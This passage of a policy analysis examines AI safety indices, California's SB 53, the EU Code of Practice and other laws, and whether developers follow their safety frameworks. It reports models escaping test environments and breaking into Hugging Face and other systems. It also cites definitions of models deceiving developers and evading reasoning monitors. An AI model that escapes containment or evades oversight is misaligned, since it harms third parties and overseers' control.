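The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and outside test results, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their letter grades. No company received an overall grade above C+.

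The overall grades are hard to interpret because they combine very different indicators. One, for instance, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Someone could reasonably oppose that call and still run a careful company. The grades for safety frameworks and for governance are more relevant here. The table compares them with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, and with SaferAI's scores.

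| Company | SaferAI score | Frameworks, winter 2025 | Frameworks, summer 2026 | Governance, winter 2025 | Governance, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C- | C- |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- | D+ | D- |
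| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

The framework grades mainly assess what the documents say. Reviewers criticized several companies for weakening their pledges to pause and for leaving it unclear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Because the two assessments are not independent, their agreement in ranking Anthropic and OpenAI highest is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

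The index defines governance fairly narrowly. Three of its four governance indicators cover whistleblowing, and the fourth covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The whistleblowing indicators partly cover conduct, because the panel considered how companies had treated employees who spoke up as well as what their policies promised. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. The clearest case was Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. These mismatches look like decoupling, though the evidence includes allegations, and a company that treats critics badly might still follow its framework before a launch.

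The index's panel also graded companies on risk assessment, counting only tests they had run, not those they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Reviewers credited them with established testing programs, but found that no company had run a controlled trial with human participants, like the one with forty biology graduates described earlier, on the flagship model that the index examined. Any habit of dangerous-capability testing at the leading developers therefore seems limited to cheaper tests. Reviewers also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations.

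Among the eight companies in both editions, the average framework grade rose slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.4 on a scale where a C is worth 2, while the average governance grade fell from 1.5 to about 1.1. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies were improving their documents ahead of legal deadlines without changing much else. But the panel's membership changed a little between editions, and experts who choose their own weights can easily move a grade by a third of a letter, so the rise in particular could be noise.

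### Companies without a framework

The differences between companies are too large to attribute to noise. In summer 2026, framework grades ranged from B- to F, and four of the nine companies had no framework. Three of those four are Chinese, and the fourth, Mistral, is French.

Two of these four companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Mistral, did not publish a framework even though they had publicly pledged to at Seoul. The other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the pledge, so they are closer to the informative cases in Tolbert and Zucker's approach. Neither has adopted a framework, which fits the view that frameworks have spread mainly where governments asked for them.

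The Chinese cases may be weak evidence, because China has its own laws and technical standards on AI, and a company there may manage similar risks by dealing with regulators without publishing a policy. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for this reason, but concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. If so, these companies may be controlling some risks without having accepted the norm that a developer should publish a framework and follow it.

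Mistral's case is different because it operates in the European Union, which has gone further than most governments in regulating AI. But its absence matters less if its models are well behind the frontier, as they may be. The institute reserves at least one place in the index for each of North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral might be included as much for its location as for its models.

Having a framework also does not guarantee a better grade. xAI has one, but its overall score of 0.65 was below those of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). Reviewers complained that nothing in xAI's procedures connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Scores vary widely even among large American developers. This much variation would be odd for a practice that everyone in the industry took for granted.

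### Low scores in a young field

The most obvious defense of the low scores is that frontier AI safety is only a few years old. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural at this stage, since it borrowed its criteria from industries with decades of practice and meant them as an aspiration. Aviation regulators can count crashes per million flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted bioweapons, so a company that published a precise probability for such an attack would largely be making it up.

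This reply works better for some criteria than for others. On analyzing risks and setting limits, the best commitments in the industry combined would score only 39%, and the median is 17%. SaferAI thinks the methods for this may not exist yet. On governance, the best commitments combined would score 75%, but the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could set them up without any new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

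xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its assessment, and both lost points on several criteria, partly because "may" had replaced firmer wording. SaferAI acknowledges that the companies might have learned that their first commitments were badly designed, or might have tightened their internal practice while simplifying the public document. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updated framework with covering more risks, including manipulation and misalignment. Two revisions are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that frameworks score low only because they are new and will improve as companies gain experience.

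The newness of safety frameworks helps excuse the companies' shortcomings, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that they have internalized the norm. A developer can be sincere and still be working out what its framework should contain. It may take for granted that it should have a framework, but not yet what the framework requires.

### The missing evidence on conduct

None of these assessments compares a company's release decisions with its framework. The *International AI Safety Report* found that outsiders have rarely assessed compliance. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is probably the closest thing to internalization that outsiders could observe. SaferAI notes that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a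 company's practices are better or worse than its document suggests.

These assessments could be badly misleading. Suppose one developer has a short framework full of "may" and "where appropriate", but its engineers would never ship a model before the evaluation team approved it. Another has precise thresholds and many firm promises, but its managers grant an exception whenever a launch is running late. SaferAI's method would rank the second developer well above the first. A study of disclosures like the one by Wang and colleagues would favor whichever company published more. The expert panel might rank them correctly, but probably only if an employee of the second company had talked to a journalist.

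## Codification in California, the European Union and elsewhere

Finnemore and Sikkink expected law to help a norm become taken for granted, and several governments have now written safety frameworks into law. But codification (writing a voluntary practice into law or an official code) also makes internalization harder to observe, because a company that publishes a framework may now be doing so only because the law requires it.

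### How a law can strengthen or weaken a norm

A law can settle what a norm requires and create routines around it, even if nobody believes in them at first. For example, if a statute requires an AI company to send the state a summary of its risk tests every three months, the evaluation team will start scheduling tests so that the results are ready in time.

A law can also replace people's own reasons for doing something. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pickups at ten day-care centers in Haifa. Six of the centers introduced a small fine for late parents, and late pickups there roughly doubled. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt they were paying for the time. When the centers dropped the fine, lateness stayed at its new level.

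Companies may respond to fines differently from the parents in the daycare study, and a large enough fine would presumably have stopped those parents from arriving late. Still, a developer that used to ask whether a model was safe enough to release might come to ask only whether releasing it was legal. The law could make publication routine at a company while also weakening the staff's own reasons for following what they publish.

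### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

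It is unclear how many companies this covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites May 2026 estimates that only three models exceed the threshold, all made by xAI or OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use.

The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The risks covered are catastrophic ones, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

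The statute doesn't say where any threshold should be or how strong a safeguard must be. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group adds that a company can drop a commitment at any time by publishing a new policy. That is nearly right, but the company must also publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. This requirement is easy to meet, but it leaves a dated record of the company's reasons, which should help outsiders judge whether revisions always loosen the limits just before a launch.

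A large developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to fulfill its framework. The developer can include this information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models. It must also regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

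Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

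In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even this incident fell outside the disclosure rules of California's SB 53, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The last of these matters most for internalization because SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty. Previously, outsiders could do little more than criticize a developer that broke its voluntary promises.

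SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can fine a developer that wrote "we will halt development" and then continued, but it would struggle to fine one that wrote "we may consider halting development". The law may therefore make companies more likely to follow their frameworks while making the frameworks weaker. The $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A company that viewed the penalty as a price, as the parents in Haifa viewed their fine, could easily afford to pay it.

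### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

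The Act covers more models than SB 53 does. Its top tier starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The Act also covers a wider range of risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter commit to giving the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and proceed with a model only if its risks stay within that limit. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity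 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The Code comes much closer than SB 53 to specifying what a company's framework should achieve. However, the framework is mainly for the AI Office. Under the Code, companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. A company could therefore satisfy the Code without the public seeing its framework.

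*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta publicly declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

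The safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories that build the most advanced models, so the total of 21 is not very informative about safety frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks had signed that chapter, while Meta, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Magic had not. Mistral was a full signatory but had no published framework.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The EU has postponed some other parts of the AI Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers.

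The Office has few staff for enforcement. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients because their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient. The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models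 in environments the models can't break out of.

Some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, European law has roughly the same gap as Californian law. Otherwise, the AI Office can request internal records that were not available for any of the assessments in the previous section. Those records would be the best evidence yet on developers' conduct, although the Office may never publish what it finds.

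### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and implement a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The final version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, so it should cover the same companies. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation.

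| | Framework | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and comply with it | 15 days | Optional, but the company must disclose its use |
| New York RAISE | Publish and implement it | 72 hours | Optional, but the company must disclose its use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and implement it | 15 days | Required |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Supply it to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with two exceptions |

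All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

### Laws modeled on company practice

Safety frameworks predate California's SB 53. One of the findings at the start of the law states that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently enough. Brookings concludes that much of the law codifies what large companies already say they do. Most of the ten subjects that a framework must address also appear in the policies METR compared.

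Influence has run both ways. CSIS attributes the similarity between American laws and the EU Code to "coevolution", in which the same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on many of the texts at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a vice chair of one of the Code's working groups and cowrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned and SB 53 drew on. People who work on these policies also move into jobs at AI companies and in government. Two writers of *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 report on how to implement SB 53, now work at Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report now works at OpenAI. This looks much like the process Finnemore and Sikkink described in government agencies, where professionals carry their standards from one employer to the next.

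The copying makes codification an ambiguous sign of internalization. Legislators may have written down a norm that the industry already accepted. If developers have internalized that norm and see SB 53 as a description of their normal work, they should comply with little fuss. But they should also comply with little fuss if the law requires nothing difficult.

The provisions that failed to become law are more informative than those that passed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The industry fought it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final version did not. SB 53 and RAISE both required outside evaluation at some point but lost that requirement before becoming law. CSIS concludes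 that the strictest proposals failed while those that resembled existing industry practice passed.

If legislators drop whatever companies strongly oppose, the surviving law will match company practice even if no company believes in any of it. Because of this selection effect, the resemblance between SB 53 and existing frameworks is weak evidence that developers have internalized the norm. The removed provisions are better evidence that they haven't, since nearly all of them dealt with outsiders checking a company's work or a company having to stop. Many developers had promised at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. If they took that promise for granted, a law requiring them to keep it would have seemed fairly unremarkable.

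A company can have reasonable grounds to oppose such a law. It might sincerely intend to hold back a dangerous model but not trust a New York court to decide which models are dangerous. It might also worry that a badly drafted definition would block a harmless one. These are stronger reasons to oppose the ban on releases than to oppose outside evaluation, which would leave the decision with the company.

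### How developers have acted toward the laws

A California State Assembly analysis lists the sponsors of SB 53 as Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which are campaign groups rather than AI companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, having already published a transparency proposal that it hoped legislators would use. The proposal would have required only the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. Anthropic had been doing this since 2023, so endorsing the bill required little change in its practices.

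OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In 2023 it advocated licensing for powerful models, a much stricter approach than anything in SB 53. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

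The generous reading is that OpenAI saw before release what a model could do, learned that the law did not cover it, and so asked for a rule against it. The request was also specific and would have imposed a duty on OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's request can also be read as commercial. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the view that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller companies may find the cost harder to absorb. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain from a law that made its rivals bear that cost too. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

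Both readings may be true, and the request is consistent with either, because a company that had internalized the norm would also want its competitors to follow it. Its content slightly favors the commercial reading. OpenAI asked for rules against the kind of incident it had just suffered and was already spending money to prevent, but it did not ask California to restore the outside evaluations dropped from SB 53. OpenAI would give stronger evidence of conviction by supporting a rule that it found inconvenient and had not already started to follow. It would also help to know whether OpenAI keeps monitoring its unreleased models if California never requires it.

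### California's proposal for state standards

California soon went well beyond what OpenAI had asked for. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. The agency recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. It also recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

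These are recommendations, which the legislature would have to turn into law. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for them. The announcement is also a political document, and part of it is an attack on President Trump.

Even so, the proposal departs from the idea behind SB 53 that companies know their own models best and should therefore design their own safeguards, with the state checking what they say. The change could be read as a judgment that self-written frameworks have failed. Newsom's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Officials would have less reason to ask for the power to shut a model down if they trusted developers to prevent such incidents.

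A strictly regulated industry can still have safety norms of its own. Airlines operate under detailed government standards, and their pilots still do safety checks as a matter of course. Many industries wrote their own rules first, and governments adopted them later, once there was enough experience to know what the rules should contain. On this view, the frameworks succeeded as a draft of later regulation. Singer and colleagues had made a similar point eight days earlier, calling SB 53 a first step meant to produce evidence for later policies.

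California's government was no longer willing to let developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so the proposal looks like a failure for that version of the norm. It looks like a partial success for the version in which every frontier developer should test for severe risks and act on the results, because it would extend that norm to more companies and set a minimum standard. The proposal is weaker evidence of whether developers had internalized either version, since an official worried about one careless company would recommend the same law as an official worried about all of them.

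### Federal preemption and the repeal test

The federal government, by contrast, has been moving to limit state AI laws. Federal law can preempt (override) state law on the same subject, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state laws.

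Then the administration became more worried about the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered requiring government review before release, but the order it issued in June made such review voluntary. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and put their main elements, including safety frameworks, into federal law.

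That draft would replace the state requirements with similar ones, so it would show little about what companies do when no law applies. The decisive test of codification is whether companies would keep a practice if the law requiring it were repealed, and a moratorium that put nothing in place of the state laws would come much closer to that test.

The answer would probably differ between the parts of SB 53. Publishing a framework takes very little effort once a company has written one, and the company might need one for Europe anyway. Suppose, with illustrative numbers again, that the probability of a developer continuing to publish after repeal is 0.95 if it has internalized the norm and 0.7 if it has not. If someone was 20% confident of internalization, that confidence should rise only to about 25% if publication continued, but fall to 4% if it stopped, which would be close to conclusive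 evidence against internalization.

The more demanding duties would make a better test. Without SB 53, a developer could stop sending summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state, and few people outside would notice. It could also break its own framework without facing a fine. If a company kept sending the summaries and following its framework with nobody checking, that would be strong evidence that compliance had become a habit. The Haifa study suggests a worse possibility, that companies would be less careful after repeal than they were before the law existed.

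California had not repealed SB 53 by early December 2026, so the closest evidence is what companies do where the law doesn't apply. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in is an unclear example. California did not require it, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, but Hugging Face might have gone public anyway, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. A clearer example would be a company disclosing an incident that no regulator requires it to report and no victim is likely to discover.

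SB 53 provides a small test of this kind because it encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26-operation threshold. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of incident reports starting in January 2027. If the summaries separate voluntary reports from required ones, they will show whether companies have submitted any voluntary reports.

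## Separate compliance documents and disputes over SB 53

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but the developer decides which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had detailed safety policies well before the law took effect. Each has since written a separate document to comply with the law and kept the older policy as a voluntary one. If the legal duty has become part of how these companies work, their model releases should show some evidence that they use the newer documents.

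### How organizations respond to a vague law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it. An employer could not tell whether the law allowed a hiring test that few Black applicants passed, for example, and the federal agency in charge could not sue private employers until 1972. Employers still wanted to show regulators, courts and their own staff that they were complying, and the easiest way was to create visible structures such as an equal opportunity office or a complaints procedure. Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to trace how these structures spread.

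Outsiders could not easily tell an equal opportunity office that changed a company's hiring from one that didn't. One officer might review every promotion, while another might file a report once a year. Edelman expected companies to respond this way whenever a law is vague about what compliance means, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced.

The structures then changed the law, as judges deciding whether an employer had acted fairly began to treat a complaints procedure as evidence that it had. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had a reasonable procedure and that the employee had failed to use it. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that organizations help shape the laws that regulate them.

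SB 53 fits Edelman's description well because it lets each company decide how strict its framework is and its penalties are small. The theory therefore predicts that developers will quickly produce a presentable document, and that regulators will come to judge compliance by whatever the leading companies have produced. The theory leaves open whether the document will be only a formality, which depends on whether the people who decide on releases use it.

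The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the law's vagueness. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Ball's argument that this flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accepts that legislators may be the wrong people to write them. But an independent board writes the accounting standards for American public companies, and few people would want a company to write the rules its auditors apply. California has not settled how detailed the frameworks should be, which Singer and colleagues list among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

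### Two pairs of documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI presumably also has a fuller, unpublished European version.

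| | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
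| Levels of capability | Risk tiers | Capability thresholds | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none | High and Critical |
| Safeguards | A general approach, with no binding safeguard for each tier, according to Gallagher | Matched to thresholds, as recommendations for the industry | "Appropriate" safeguards, not matched to tiers | Before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical |
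| Status under SB 53 | The company's legal framework | Voluntary | The company's legal framework | Voluntary, though the legal framework refers to it |

The table shows Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but presents them as recommendations for industry-wide safety. Anthropic's own duties are now mainly to publish risk reports and a safety roadmap, with outside review of some reports. Neither version contains the unilateral promise to pause that was in the policy until February.

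OpenAI's two documents overlap more. A model is in Tier 2 for biology if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is in Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The older Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical in almost the same words. The top cyber tier also repeats the framework's definition of Critical, which includes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

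The main addition is loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3 it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and it can hide its actions so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It sets no tiers for manipulation and says that monitoring after release may work better for that risk than testing before release.

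The documents differ most in what happens once a model reaches a tier. If OpenAI's testers find that a new model belongs in Tier 2 for biology, then under the Frontier Governance Framework they should apply appropriate safeguards and not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI judges that risk by the size and likelihood of the harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the document doesn't specify which safeguards would be enough for Tier 2. The testers would have to check the Preparedness Framework for what High capability requires. A legal document can be more specific, as in the example framework METR (2025) had already published, which draws mainly on the EU Code and describes safeguards for each risk tier.

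Which promises are legally binding is less clear than the table suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployments. A prosecutor could argue that this makes part of the Preparedness Framework binding too. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could still be liable for lying about following a voluntary policy, though it would face much less legal risk for interpreting that policy loosely.

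Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two developers that clearly have separate compliance documents. METR's December 2025 list gives a single framework for each of the other ten companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But the list dates from the month before SB 53 took effect, gives only one document each for Anthropic and OpenAI as well, and does not record which document each company would rely on in California. It therefore can't show whether the others also came to use two.

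### Why a company might want two

A legal compliance document and a working safety policy serve different purposes. California's law uses a computing threshold to determine which models it covers and defines a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, while the EU Code also covers manipulation. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework uses no legal computing threshold and may define catastrophic risk differently. A company with a single document might have to rewrite its safety policy whenever a legislature changed a definition. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says the newer compliance document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

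A developer might also keep its most demanding commitments out of the legal compliance document so that its lawyers have no reason to weaken them. Similarly, a hospital that must report its infection rate to the state might set its surgeons a demanding internal target. If the state fined the hospital every time it missed that target, the hospital would soon choose an easier one.

Gallagher sees the same arrangement as a way to avoid accountability. Anthropic is legally bound only by its vague commitments, not its detailed ones. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. OpenAI's document gives this view some support, since the company's legal department oversees updates and determines which ones are needed. But the legal department does not have sole control, because safety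 staff can propose changes and a board committee reviews the important ones.

The timing of OpenAI's separate legal framework is slightly suspicious. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the model did not need the safeguards. Three months later OpenAI had published the legal framework, which ties no safeguards to its tiers. An accused company might well want a document that is harder to violate. But the EU was about to gain enforcement powers in August, which gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to publish the document that spring.

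If keeping the compliance document separate from the voluntary policy protects ambitious promises, the voluntary policy should stay ambitious. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause only about two months after separating the two. In December, it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that voluntary transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law did not cover the promise to pause because that promise was in the voluntary policy.

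A single document might not have kept the promise in place either. SB 53 lets a company revise its legal framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, and Anthropic publicly explained its February revision anyway. Having two documents matters more when a company breaks a promise that is still in force, because the company risks a fine if the promise is in the legal framework but mainly risks criticism if it is only in the voluntary policy.

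Reading the documents cannot confirm either the benign or the critical view, because a framework's effect depends on what the company does in practice. A thin compliance framework would do little harm if the company followed a demanding policy, and the release team would have to use a thorough framework for it to do much good.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's releases after May 2026 are early evidence of whether staff used the new document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had released three major models without publishing a risk tier in any of the four categories. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the law lets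 companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to the findings it publishes in its system cards and safety frameworks, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. The company had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under that framework and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cyberattacks.

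The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others. It fails for manipulation, because OpenAI's framework has no manipulation tiers to assign. The omission for cyberattacks looks clerical, because the definition of Critical is nearly identical to that of Tier 3, so anyone who knew Astra's rating could work out its tier.

For loss of control, however, a reader cannot infer the missing tier from OpenAI's other ratings because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI had more reason to assess loss of control than any other risk.

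Whether the omission was illegal depends on a few phrases in OpenAI's document. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it considerable discretion. Elsewhere it says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also says that it documents its assessment results in a report for each model, and SB 53 requires it to publish such reports. Together, these passages give the Midas Project a reasonable case that OpenAI should have published a loss-of-control tier. OpenAI could answer that it reviewed the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, or that tiers it calls exploratory were not yet practicable to use.

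(Fortune's article also says that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier. The framework contains no such commitment, so OpenAI could not have broken one.)

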